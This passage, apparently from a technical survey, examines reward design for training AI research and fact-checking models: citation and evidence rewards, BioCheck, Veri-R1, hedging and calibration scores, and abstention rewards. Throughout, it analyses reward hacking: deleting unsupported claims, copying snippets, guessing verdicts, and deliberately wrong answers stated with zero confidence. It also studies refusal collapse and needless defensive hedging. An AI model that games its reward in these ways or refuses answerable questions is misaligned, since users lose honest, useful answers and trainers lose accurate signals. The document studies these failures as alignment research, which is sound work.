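| Resistance claim | None, although it needs one | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The average *f* is 0.56. All three identifiers exist, so the reward is 0.6 × 0.56 + 0.4, or 0.73. If the model found a snippet that fully supports the resistance claim, the reward would rise to 0.93. If it deleted the claim, the reward would rise nearly as much, to 0.90, but the parent would not learn about resistance. Only the list of criteria can discourage the model from deleting the claim.

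The precision term has very little effect. A text that supports a claim is also relevant to it, so *p* is almost never 0 unless *r* is also 0. Because the judge reads the snippets together, adding three irrelevant snippets to one that supports the claim doesn't lower the reward unless the extra text confuses the judge.

The format term has a similar weakness. If all three claims cited real but irrelevant snippets, the answer would score 0.40, while the same answer without citations would score 0. Saqlain's experiment showed that the existence of a cited source is weak evidence that it supports the claim.

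### What happened to the citations in training

On ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of questions about scientific literature, citation precision rose from 65.3 to 90.5 percent during reinforcement learning, and citation recall from 51.6 to 71.6 percent. OpenAI's Deep Research scored 77.4 and 43.1 percent on the same measures. The benchmark's judge was a Gemini model, while the judge in training was GPT-4.1-mini, so the improvement probably doesn't come only from overfitting to the training judge.

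It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the citation reward, because the model was being trained on other rewards at the same time. Shao and colleagues switched the citation reward off after 650 of the 4,000 training steps because it had stopped improving performance and the many calls to the judge made training much slower. Each step produced 256 answers, so if these had about 36 citations each, as the finished model's benchmark answers did, the judge would have had to assess roughly 9,000 citations per step.

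They also continued training from step 650 to step 1,300 both with and without the citation reward. The average score over four benchmarks was 60.6 with the reward and 61.2 without. This comparison doesn't measure the reward's effect in the first 650 steps, when most of the gain in citation quality may have occurred. Citation quality later dropped, and the researchers turned the reward back on at step 3,350.

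*DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for two intermediate versions of the model. Recall fell from 76.1 percent at step 1,000 to 73.7 percent at step 1,900 and 71.6 percent in the final model. Precision stayed between 88 and 91 percent. The model therefore learned most of how to cite early in training. Zhu and colleagues kept a citation reward throughout the training of their own model, with a weight of 0.2 against 0.5 for the criteria. That model's precision rose from 83.9 to 91.5 percent and its recall from 61.4 to 72.2 percent.

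A model can also earn the citation reward by copying snippets word for word. Each snippet then fully supports its claim, but the reader gets a string of quotations. DR Tulu's training partly guards against this. At each step, a language model compares the new answers and writes additional criteria, some of which deduct points for bad habits such as copying.

### Rewarding a complete chain of evidence

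DR Tulu's citation reward covers only the claims an answer makes. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) start instead from the question, which a language model splits into the facts a full solution must establish. Each training question has a short, known answer that takes several steps to find.

Take the question "At which hospital did the discoverer of the first antibiotic made from a mold work?" A full solution has to establish that penicillin comes from a mold, that Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, and that Fleming worked at St Mary's Hospital. A judge gives credit for each of these facts if it passes three tests:

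- The response names the people or things involved.
- The pages that the response cites support the fact.
- Other supported facts connect it to the final answer.

If the response names all three and cites pages about penicillin's origin and Fleming's workplace, but none about who discovered penicillin, it gets credit for only one fact out of three, Fleming's workplace. The fact about the mold doesn't count because the uncited discovery is the only link between penicillin and the hospital.

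This share, which Zhang and colleagues call a citation-aware rubric reward, matters only if the final answer is right:

reward = 0.7 × *correct* + 0.3 × *correct* × *share of facts established*

*Correct* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the program first divides the share by the highest share in the group of responses. If another response established all three facts, the example scores 0.7 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.80. A correct answer with no evidence scores 0.70, and a wrong answer scores 0 regardless of its citations. The program reads at most 20 of the web addresses in a response, to stop the model from citing pages in bulk.

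Adding the evidence term to the reward improved results on BrowseComp, a hard web-search benchmark. A model with 30 billion parameters answered 20.5 percent of the questions correctly before reinforcement learning. Training with a reward for the right answer alone lowered this to 18.9 percent, while training with the evidence term raised it to 24.8 percent. In these tests the model could process twice as much text as in training. With the training limit, the gap was smaller, at 16.0 percent for the answer-only reward and 17.9 percent with the evidence term.

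The method has two limits when applied to scientific answers. It needs a known final answer, which most open research questions lack. It also pools all the cited pages before judging the facts, so a response can pass even if every citation is attached to the wrong sentence.

In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) hide a citation in a published computer science paper and give the model a reward of 1 if it finds the cited paper and 0 otherwise. After training, a model with 4 billion parameters found the cited paper for 59.8 percent of 299 test passages, up from 49.4 percent. This is useful practice in searching, but the reward treats an equally good alternative source as a failure and gives full credit for the cited paper even if it doesn't support the sentence.

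### A faithful citation of a weak paper

A citation reward measures whether a claim matches its source, but not whether the source is reliable. Suppose one answer says that preventive antibiotics reduce repeat urinary infections in children and cites the 2019 Cochrane review, while another says that they seem to have no effect and cites the 2022 expert consensus. Both claims match their sources, so both answers get the full citation reward of 1, and the reward doesn't train the model to prefer either source.

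A small, poorly controlled trial can even be easier to cite, because its abstract may state one clear result that a model can repeat almost exactly. A careful account of 16 trials has to combine several numbers and reservations. A judge who sees only a few snippets may find that they only partly support this account, in which case the weaker answer would get a higher reward.

Better criteria can partly compensate. Zhu and colleagues first collect documents on a topic, then write both the training question and the scoring criteria from them. To test the criteria, they took 750 reports and replaced three to five facts in each with plausible errors. The original report scored higher than the altered one in 93.9 percent of pairs under their criteria, compared with 86.8 percent under criteria that a model wrote after running a search on the finished question. But three to five errors are easier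 to notice than one. The criteria also depend on about three passages for each point, taken from whichever documents the program found, so an unrepresentative paper could become the standard for grading.

A checker that searches for evidence on both sides of a claim addresses the problem more directly, because the answering model no longer chooses the sources.

### BioCheck's four-part reward

BioCheck, from *Generating Biomedical Fact-Checking Reports with RL-Enhanced Agentic Search* (Wang, Ma and Ni, 2026), is a checker based on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. For each claim, it searches PubMed up to five times and reads the titles and abstracts of five papers per search. It then writes a report that lists supporting and refuting papers, quotes a sentence from each, weighs the two sides and gives a verdict.

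The researchers trained it on about 500 claims from SciFact. For every claim the model wrote eight reports, and the GRPO method compared their rewards:

reward = *label* + 0.5 × *search* + *evidence* − *invention*

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Label | 1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0 |
| Search | The share of queries that combine keywords with AND or OR |
| Evidence | A score for the papers on each side, added together |
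| Invention | The share of listed papers that the search didn't return, or whose quoted sentence doesn't closely match the abstract |

To compute the evidence term, a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B estimates the probability that each abstract supports the claim, or refutes it if the report lists it on that side. A probability of 0.5 or less counts as 0. For *N* papers on one side, the score is

*average probability* × (1 − *e*^(−*N*))

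The second factor is 0.63 for one paper, 0.86 for two and 0.95 for three, so the model gains substantially from finding a second and third paper but almost nothing from a tenth. Adding weak papers can also lower the score. Two papers at 0.9 give a score of 0.78. A third at 0.9 raises it to 0.86, but a third that doesn't support the claim lowers it to 0.57. This protects against padding better than the FactGRPO reward does.

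However, the formula can score a report with the wrong verdict above one with the right verdict. Because the program adds the scores for the two sides, the evidence term can reach almost 2, while a right verdict adds only 1. A report with three perfect papers on each side and the wrong verdict scores 1.90 from these two terms, while one with the right verdict and a single perfect paper scores 1.63. Wang and colleagues wanted the model to look for evidence on both sides, and accuracy still rose in training, so this may seldom matter for SciFact's claims, but it could matter more for questions with a large, mixed literature.

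The term also doesn't account for study quality. A mouse experiment and a large randomized trial count the same if their abstracts state the claim equally clearly.

### What the extra terms added

Wang and colleagues trained another version with only the label reward to see what the extra terms contributed. The table gives the accuracy of both versions on claims labeled "supported" or "refuted". The evidence score is the average probability, as estimated by the scoring model, that the papers a report lists for its verdict support it.

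| Version | Accuracy, SciFact | Accuracy, HealthFC | Evidence score, SciFact | Evidence score, HealthFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80.1% | 70.3% | 66.8% | 73.0% |
| Label reward only | 89.0% | 72.2% | 64.0% | 72.4% |
| Four-part reward | 90.1% | 77.4% | 70.5% | 74.4% |

On SciFact, training with the label reward alone produced nearly the whole gain in accuracy, falling short by one percentage point, or about two claims. But the version trained with only this reward listed weaker evidence than before, and little of its gain carried over to HealthFC, a set of health questions from Cochrane Austria that neither version had seen in training. Its average F1 over the labels on HealthFC fell from 70.3 to 66.1, perhaps because it had begun to give one verdict too often.

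Rao and colleagues' small checker also learned a shortcut when they rewarded it for correct verdicts. With a few hundred training claims, a model can learn a lot about what SciFact's true and false claims look like without learning to judge papers. The evidence term weakens the incentive to use such shortcuts by rewarding the model for finding papers that bear on the claim.

The four-part reward raised accuracy on HealthFC by 7 percentage points, or 23 of the 327 questions. The trained model did better on both datasets than the much larger GPT-5.2 in the same set-up without training (81.2 and 72.5 percent). The rate of invented papers and quotations on SciFact also fell by about 20 percentage points.

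The evidence scores should be treated with some caution because the model that computed them also supplied the reward. When GPT-4o computed them instead, the four-part version still scored highest, with 69.9 percent on SciFact compared with 64.7 percent before training.

### What a checker learns without open questions

BioCheck's training and tests left out every claim labeled "not enough information" (NEI), because a claim with no evidence in SciFact's small collection may have some in PubMed. In such cases, rewarding the checker for answering NEI would teach it to ignore the evidence it had found.

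But leaving these claims out teaches the checker a different bad habit, which is to guess when its searches turn up nothing useful. A guess between "supported" and "refuted" is right about half the time and earns 0.5 on average from the label term, while answering NEI earns 0 because NEI is never the right answer in training. The checker's instructions also encourage guessing, since they call for one of the two definite verdicts and allow NEI only after it has used up its searches.

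This could greatly reduce accuracy on HealthFC, where 423 of the 750 questions are labeled NEI. If BioCheck gave a definite verdict on all 750 and kept its accuracy of 77 percent on the other 327, it would be right about 253 questions, or 34 percent. Nobody has reported how often it would return NEI. Its 90 percent on SciFact also isn't comparable with the 62 percent of Saqlain's agents, because only the agents' test included NEI claims.

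Rewards from such a checker would be least reliable on open questions. An answer that presented an unproven treatment effect as fact would be rewarded whenever the checker happened to label it "supported".

One sample report shows the limits of allowing only two labels, "supported" and "refuted". The claim is that azo food dyes cause attention deficit disorder and hyperactivity in children, and the official label is "supported". Before training, the model answered "refuted", reasoning that the trials conflicted and that the effect seemed limited to sensitive children. Its report was poor and included two papers that its searches hadn't returned, one of them under the identifier "6". After training, it found a meta-analysis of 15 placebo-controlled trials that reported a small average effect, and it answered "supported". But one of the papers it listed as refuting the claim had tested sugar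 and aspartame, not dyes. The trained model's research was clearly better, but the untrained model's doubts about a general causal claim were not unreasonable, and neither label expresses them well.

### Discounting right verdicts with the wrong evidence

He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, did include NEI claims in training. They trained two checkers with 3 billion parameters on general claims for which annotators had marked the evidence. The reward is:

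reward = 2 × *correct label* × *w* + *overlap* + *format*

*Overlap* is the number of evidence items that the checker found and the annotators also marked, divided by the number of distinct items in the two lists combined. *Format* is 1 if the output follows the required layout. The weight *w* is 1 if the checker found all the marked evidence, 0.5 if it found more than half, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose annotators marked two sentences as the evidence for a supported claim.

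| Checker's output | Label part | Overlap | Format | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right label, both sentences | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4.00 |
| Right label, both sentences and an irrelevant one | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 3.67 |
| Right label, one of the sentences | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.50 |
| Wrong label, one of the sentences | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.50 |

A right verdict based on half the evidence gets no more reward than a wrong one, whereas BioCheck's reward always gives a right verdict the full point and adds the evidence term to it.

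Without the weight, the checker based on Qwen2.5 began to skip evidence after about 60 training steps. The share of its outputs that covered all the marked evidence dropped sharply, even though the overlap term still rewarded it for finding evidence, apparently because it could often guess the label from part of the evidence. With the weight, both checkers more often gave the right label together with all the marked evidence.

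For claims whose true label is NEI, *w* is always 1, because such claims often have no evidence to find. This gives the checker the opposite incentive from BioCheck's. When its search fails, guessing "support" earns nothing from the label part even if the guess is right, while answering NEI earns 2 points if the claim is NEI.

The results on SciFact, which wasn't part of the training data, fit that incentive. The test had equal numbers of supported, refuted and NEI claims. The share of claims for which the Qwen checker gave both the right label and exactly the right evidence rose from 22.8 to 38.8 percent. It rose from 64 to 90 percent on NEI claims, but only from 2 to 11 percent on supported claims and from 3 to 15 percent on refuted ones.

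The checker's label accuracy, ignoring evidence, rose from 54.4 to 63.4 percent. He and colleagues relaxed the evidence requirement for NEI claims, so the NEI figures should be close to label accuracy. If so, the checker labeled about half of the supported and refuted claims correctly both before and after training, and nearly all of the gain came from NEI claims. The checker based on Llama 3.2 improved on both NEI claims and the rest. By the same calculation, its accuracy on supported and refuted claims rose from about 50 to 63 percent.

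Veri-R1's reward also depends on a complete list of the right evidence, which is rarely available for scientific claims. SciFact-Open's annotators found 19 abstracts with evidence on whether obesity is partly genetic. If the list contained only one of them, a checker that cited three others would receive no reward for a correct verdict. BioCheck's reward would give credit for all three, but only if the scoring model interprets them correctly.

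## Hedged findings and how strongly a claim may be stated

A "support" verdict means that a paper and a claim agree in direction. It doesn't show whether the claim is worded more strongly than the evidence allows.

A hedged claim contains wording such as "may", "suggests" or "probably", which lowers its certainty. Whether a hedge is appropriate depends on keeping apart:

- the certainty that the sentence expresses
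- the certainty that its authors hold
- the certainty that the evidence warrants

How strongly researchers word a finding often differs from how confident they are in it. A researcher convinced that a drug works may still write "may" because a reviewer asked for caution or because colleagues in the field write that way. In *Measuring and Analyzing Subjective Uncertainty in Scientific Communications*, Shao and Sourati (2025) scored the concluding sentences of abstracts in ten fields and found that expressed certainty varies by field, year and country. They also labeled 949 sentences from life-science papers by hand and found that 70 percent were neutral, meaning neither hedged nor emphatic, so a sentence without a hedge does not necessarily express confidence.

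### How medicine grades certainty

Medical reviewers commonly use a method called GRADE to rate the certainty of evidence. It has four levels, and reviewers rate each outcome, such as infections or side effects, separately (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, 2024). The table paraphrases the definitions in Cochrane's *Assessing the certainty of evidence* (2021) and adds wording that reviewers often use.

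| Level | Meaning | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect is very likely close to the estimate | X reduces Y |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate, but could be substantially different | X probably reduces Y |
| Low | The true effect may be substantially different | X may reduce Y |
| Very low | The true effect is likely to be substantially different | The evidence is very uncertain |

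Evidence from randomized trials starts with a rating of "high", and evidence from observational studies usually starts at "low". Reviewers then lower the rating if the studies have a high risk of bias, disagree with each other, address a slightly different question or give imprecise estimates, or if studies with unwelcome results probably went unpublished. They can sometimes raise the rating of observational evidence, for example when the effect is very large.

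### One abstract and three sentences

Suppose an abstract reports a randomized trial of drug X in 200 children, in which the doctors and families knew who was taking the drug. Infection Y occurred in 10 of the 100 children who took the drug and 22 of the 100 who didn't. The risk ratio is 0.45, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.23 to 0.91. The abstract concludes that X prevents Y.

A reviewer using GRADE might lower the certainty of the evidence from high to low, taking off one level for the lack of blinding and another for imprecision, since there were only 32 infections. The abstract's conclusion expresses high certainty, and readers can't tell from the text how sure the authors are.

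| Claim in a model's answer | Likely verdict | Fit with the evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| X prevents Y | Support | Too strong | Good trials that find no benefit |
| X may prevent Y | Support | About right | Only evidence strong enough to rule out a benefit |
| One trial suggests X prevents Y | Support | About right, and more informative | Showing that the trial doesn't exist or found something else |

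A checker limited to "support", "refute" and "not enough information" would probably give the same verdict to "X prevents Y", "X may prevent Y" and "one trial found that X prevents Y". But "X may prevent Y" is far harder to refute than "X prevents Y". The claim about one trial is about the literature, so it would remain true even if ten later trials found no benefit.

### Overgeneralization in model summaries

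Models often state findings more broadly than the researchers did. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals. They counted a conclusion as "generalized" if it described a whole category without a quantity ("statins reduce heart attacks"), stated a result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

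The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts had a generalized conclusion, and how many of the newer models' summaries of them did. One prompt asked only for a summary, and another told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
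| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking the models for accuracy made most of them worse. For the full articles, the odds of a generalized conclusion were nearly five times as high in model summaries as in summaries medical experts wrote for other doctors.

These figures don't measure the rate of false statements. Changing "reduced" to "reduces" counts as a generalization even if the evidence justifies it, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether it did. Some changes clearly matter, though. One abstract reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama's summary called the drug effective and safe for this group and left out the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

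All of these models are now old. A newer study, *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), asked 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 to judge findings stated in a generic form ("statins reduce..."), in the past tense or with a hedge. Laypeople judged the generic statements to be more credible and more widely applicable than most scientists did, and the two models rated them higher still. The study did not test summaries, but its results suggest that a model used as a checker may not notice when a generic claim goes too far.

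### Abstracts may sound surer than the papers

A checker that reads only abstracts may also be comparing claims with the most confident version of a finding. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) gave the open model GPT-OSS 120B about 14,000 full articles from eight journals and had it rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly each article's abstract, discussion and conclusion stated the main result.

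In six of the eight journals, the discussion had the lowest average rating. The abstract was strongest in some of them, including the healthcare journal, and the conclusion in others. The humanities and social science journals showed little difference between the sections.

All eight journals belong to one publisher, MDPI, and nobody compared the ratings with human judgments. Thelwall considers that comparison unnecessary because the question is how models interpret the text. The results also don't show that the abstracts overstate the evidence, since the discussions could be too cautious. Still, a model that learns to match the wording of abstracts may well sound more certain than the researchers do in their discussions.

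### Measuring overstatement

*RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) scores the strength of a claim separately from its direction. It uses 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine learning papers. Eight language models selected evidence for each claim from the body of the paper, then rated the claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). They rated each claim once from the paper alone and again with each of its peer reviews.

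In a small test of these ratings, two researchers judged 30 claims. Agreement between the models and the researchers was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. James and colleagues then trained smaller models to predict the average rating. Training raised the agreement of the best one, which has 8 billion parameters, with that average from 0.32 to 0.58. Its predictions are useful for ranking claims but too imprecise to settle a close case.

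To test whether the trained model responds to wording, the researchers gave it four versions of one finding, each with the same evidence. The finding was that a model's numerical representations of sentences move toward the origin, or zero point, during training.

| Wording | Overstatement score |
|---|---|
| Formally proves that the representations converge at the origin | 0.85 |
| Finds a "consistent" inward movement that clarifies neglected regions | 0.60 |
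| Finds that the representations move toward the origin, with more areas now well defined | 0.20 |
| Observations suggest that this movement is one of several processes | 0.10 |

The scores rise with the strength of the wording, as they should. But the scale doesn't penalize understatement, and here the most cautious version got the best score. If a training program rewarded only low overstatement scores, the model would learn to say as little as possible.

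### Why rewarding support fails in both directions

If extraction removes the hedges, as it could in the antibiotics example, "X may prevent Y" and "X prevents Y" get the same reward, so training doesn't favor the more careful claim.

Keeping the hedges can make a doubtful claim as likely to be judged supported as a well-established one. Suppose that, when stated flatly, a well-established claim has a 90 percent chance of a "support" verdict and a doubtful claim has a 40 percent chance. Suppose also that adding "may" raises both chances to 97 percent.

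| How the answer is worded | Expected claim precision |
|---|---|
| All ten claims stated flatly | 75% |
| Only the three doubtful claims hedged | 92% |
| All ten claims hedged | 97% |

The second answer is the most useful because readers can tell from its hedges which claims to doubt. The third scores higher, although its hedges are uninformative.

### Needless hedging in GPT models

Recent GPT models already hedge needlessly in some situations. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked each of 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs to hold up under peer review. The paragraphs came from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. Another model then counted qualifications with no basis in the original paragraph, such as a new doubt about the method.

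| Writer | Unsupported qualifications per 100 words, results paragraphs | Same, discussion paragraphs | Authors' claims softened | Authors' claims retracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.04 | 0.00 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 0.00 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.30 | 1.32 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 12% | 0.4% |

None of the models added such qualifications when the prompt asked only for polishing. Asking for scientific accuracy, without mentioning reviewers, was enough to restore most of the qualifications in GPT-6 Astra's revisions.

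Some of this caution was justified. Two doctoral students checked a sample of the changes against the full papers. They agreed that 18 of GPT-6 Astra's changes were retractions, and none of these retracted a claim that both students considered supported. The added qualifications were less useful. The students checked 60 of them, mostly GPT-6 Astra's, and both called 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong.

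The study also had two AI reviewers score the revisions. They gave higher scores to revisions that anticipated a reviewer's concerns than to those that were only polished. When another model deleted only the unsupported qualifications, the overall score fell by an average of 0.82 points out of 10. Part of that drop may come from lost content, because longer cuts lowered the score more. Four human readers, by contrast, found GPT-6 Astra's cautious revisions harder to read than its polished ones and thought the authors sounded less certain.

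Liao and colleagues can't say whether training caused the habit, but their results suggest that using an AI reviewer's score as a reward would encourage it.

### A score that makes honesty pay

The solution is to have the checker judge the claim without its hedge ("X prevents Y") while the training program records how likely the answer made the claim sound. The program then scores the answer by comparing that probability with the checker's verdict.

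The standard tool for this comparison is the Brier score, which squares the difference between a stated probability *q* and the outcome. Let the outcome be 1 if the claim is right and 0 if it is wrong. As a reward, the score is

−(*q* − *outcome*)²

Suppose the model believes that the claim has a probability *p* of being right. Its expected reward is

−[*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²] = −(*q* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*)

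The model can't change the last term by choosing *q*. The first term is never positive, and it is zero only when *q* = *p*. The expected reward is therefore highest when the model states exactly the probability it believes.

For example, if *p* is 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected reward of −0.21, stating 0.5 or 0.9 gives −0.25, and stating 1 gives −0.30. Squaring the difference is essential because if the penalty were just the size of the difference, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for stating 0.7 and only 0.30 for stating 1, which would reward exaggeration.

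The Brier score has a loophole when the model also chooses its answer. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer and states a probability of 0 gets a perfect score. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking, and show that it can happen in training on ordinary question sets. The remedy, which they credit to Damani and colleagues, is to add a reward for being right:

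reward = *outcome* − (*q* − *outcome*)²

If the model is honest about its confidence, its expected reward is now *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*². This rises with *p*, so the model does best by giving the answer it thinks most likely to be right. This result depends on the size of the Brier penalty relative to the reward for a correct answer. If the penalty counted double, an honest answer with a 20 percent chance of being right would earn 0.2 − 2 × 0.16 = −0.12 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated probability of 0 would earn 0.

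The table applies the combined reward to the two wordings, supposing that "prevents" stands for a probability of 0.95 and "may prevent" for 0.50.

| Probability the model believes | Expected reward for "X prevents Y" | Expected reward for "X may prevent Y" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Now overstating a doubtful finding and hedging an established one both cost the model 0.20.

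Developers may consider overstatement worse than excessive caution, especially in medicine. Tan and colleagues describe rewards that penalize the two errors differently but still favor honesty. If a model states confidence *q*, one such reward is *q* for a right answer and *q* + ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. If its chance of being right is 0.7, stating 0.9 instead of 0.7 lowers the expected reward by about 0.13, while stating 0.5 lowers it by only about 0.05.

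The combined reward still gives models an incentive to make textbook claims, because an honest claim earns 0.96 on average if its probability of being true is 0.98, but only 0.25 if that probability is 0.5.

### What the probability refers to

Training with these rewards has become common. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes the combined reward as a way to discourage guessing, and *RL-ARC* (2026) applies it to the confidence the model states both in its reasoning and with its answer. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) rewards the model when its correct answers to a question agree with each other and its incorrect ones disagree, so that agreement between answers becomes a sign of confidence and the model doesn't need to state it.

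These methods need to know which answers are right. A literature-based reward has only the checker's verdict, and the model will learn to predict that. Suppose a checker passes 92 percent of true claims and 65 percent of false ones, as in the earlier example based on Alibaba's medical model. If the model gives a claim a 50 percent chance of being true, the chance of a "support" verdict is

0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.785

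The model gets its best expected Brier score by stating 79 percent confidence, which accurately reflects how likely the checker is to accept the claim but is far too high for the claim itself.

Weak studies cause a similar error. A checker that reads only the abstract of the trial of drug X will return "support", which counts as an outcome of 1, so the model learns to state the finding boldly. It would be better to replace the outcome with a target that reflects the strength of the evidence, such as a value based on a GRADE rating. By the same algebra, the model then does best by stating the target. But GRADE's definitions contain no probabilities, so developers would have to choose the values. A recent version, Core GRADE, makes this somewhat easier by rating the certainty that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold, such as the smallest important benefit.

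The program also has to turn hedge words into probabilities. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses a dictionary that gives each hedging expression a distribution of confidence levels, based on how a group of language models, standing in for readers, interpret it. A model then rewrites an answer with hedges that fit the desired confidence. A distribution is more realistic than a single number because some readers take "may" to mean "probably" and others "possibly". But the study of generic statements shows that models and people can interpret the same sentence differently, and hedging habits vary between fields.

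Stating confidence as a number avoids this translation. *LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train models to add a numerical confidence score to every statement in a long answer. On three sets of questions, these scores matched the accuracy of the statements better than scores from existing methods did, and they were 20 times faster to produce than confidence estimates based on comparing many answers. An answer full of numbers is tiring to read, but a program could use the numbers in training and convert them into words for the reader.

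### Rewards for not answering

A model can also decline to answer. *KnowRL*, one of the five methods that Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce, gives +2 for a correct answer, +1 for an explicit refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. It also adds as much as 1 point for facts in the model's reasoning that a knowledge base supports, and adds or subtracts 1 point for format.

If the model has a probability *p* of being right, an attempt earns an average of 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1 from the first part of the reward. This exceeds the +1 for refusing only if *p* is above 2/3. A model that assigns a finding a 60 percent chance of being right would therefore score better by refusing, even though a hedged answer might help the reader.

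Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) report in *KnowRL* that the method reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's wrong answers on 300 difficult factual questions from 78 to 58 percent, while refusals rose from 20 to 41 percent. The model became better at refusing, which has some value, but it answered only 5 of the 300 questions correctly both before and after.

In four of the reruns by Amatya and colleagues, the model ended up refusing 97 to 100 percent of the time. Two of these used the settings in the released code, where the learning rate is ten times the paper's. The other two used the paper's settings but skipped its first stage, in which the model imitates example answers. With that stage and the lower learning rate, refusals stayed near 0.2 percent, so the reward doesn't always lead to collapse.

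They also tested the model that Ren and colleagues had released, on 500 questions. It refused 93 percent of them, compared with 10 percent for the original model. Its reported accuracy rose from 2.0 to 5.7 percent, but only because the measure leaves out refusals. Correct answers fell from nine to two.

*KARL* (2026) explains how such a collapse can start. Early in training, many GRPO groups contain only wrong answers and refusals. If seven wrong answers each earn −1 and one refusal earns +1, the refusal's advantage is about +2.6. Cutting the refusal's reward to −0.9 leaves its advantage at about +2.6, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks in proportion. Once every answer in the group is a refusal, the model stops learning from that question.

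A confidence reward is more gradual than a fixed reward for abstaining. Suppose a quiz scores a right answer as 1, an abstention as 0 and a wrong answer as −*t*/(1 − *t*). Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds *t*. Tan and colleagues show that averaging this quiz over many values of *t* produces a reward that favors honest confidence. If the weight on each threshold is 2(1 − *t*), the result is the Brier reward with the added point for being right. The model can then state a doubtful finding with low confidence instead of having to either assert it confidently or abstain.

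For scientific questions, the grader also has to distinguish "I don't know" from "the studies are too weak to tell". The second is the correct answer for cat's claw and joint disease, and a grader that treated it as a refusal would give it +1 instead of +2.

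## Findings that hold only under certain conditions

A hedge expresses how sure the writer is of a finding, while a condition limits where the finding applies. "Long-term antibiotics may reduce repeat urinary infections" is hedged. "Long-term antibiotics reduce repeat urinary infections in children who have already had one" is conditional, because it covers only a stated group of patients. A conditional finding can still be certain. For example, water certainly boils at 100°C at sea-level pressure, but it boils at a lower temperature on a mountain.

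Hedging a claim doesn't make up for leaving out a condition. If every trial enrolled only children, "antibiotics may reduce infections in people of all ages" is still too broad, and an adult reader can't tell from "may" that the doubt is mostly about adults. A confidence reward would likewise train the model to state a lower probability for the broad claim, but not to name the group for which the probability is high.

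### The usual conditions and the PICO scheme

| Condition | Finding | Where it may not hold |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Long-term antibiotics reduce repeat urinary infections in children who have had one | Adults, or children who have never had one |
| Dose | A low dose taken for months prevents infections | A short course at full dose |
| Comparison | Nitrofurantoin leads to fewer resistant infections than trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole | Nitrofurantoin compared with no drug |
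| Outcome | Symptoms of depression improve after weight-loss surgery | Self-harm after the same surgery |
| Time | Certain antibody drugs reduced deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021 | Patients infected with the later omicron variant |
| Species | Rapamycin extends the lives of fruit flies | Humans |
| Assumption | One problem has no fast algorithm, provided that another has none | If the assumption is false |

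*Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025), a guide to rating medical evidence, gives the example of antibody drugs for COVID-19. The drugs bind to the virus's spike protein, which changed when omicron took over. Laboratory tests then showed that the drugs neutralized the virus much less well, and a guideline panel strongly recommended against them without waiting for new trials. The old trials were not wrong, but their patients had earlier variants of the virus.

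Medical researchers state such conditions using PICO, which stands for population, intervention, comparator and outcome. For the benefit claim in the example answer, the population is children who have had a urinary infection, the intervention is long-term, low-dose antibiotics, the comparator is a placebo or no treatment, and the outcome is another infection. In *Defining the criteria for including studies and how they will be grouped*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, McKenzie, Brennan and colleagues (2024) advise reviewers to settle these elements before looking for studies. The population element covers age, severity of disease and care setting, and the intervention element covers a drug's dose, duration and route into the body. PICO has no element for assumptions, so it suits clinical claims better than mathematical ones.

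Studies often fit a question only partly. McKenzie and colleagues give the example of a review about children under 16 and a trial of people aged 12 to 18. If the trial doesn't report the younger patients separately, the reviewers must either include some patients who are too old or lose the data.

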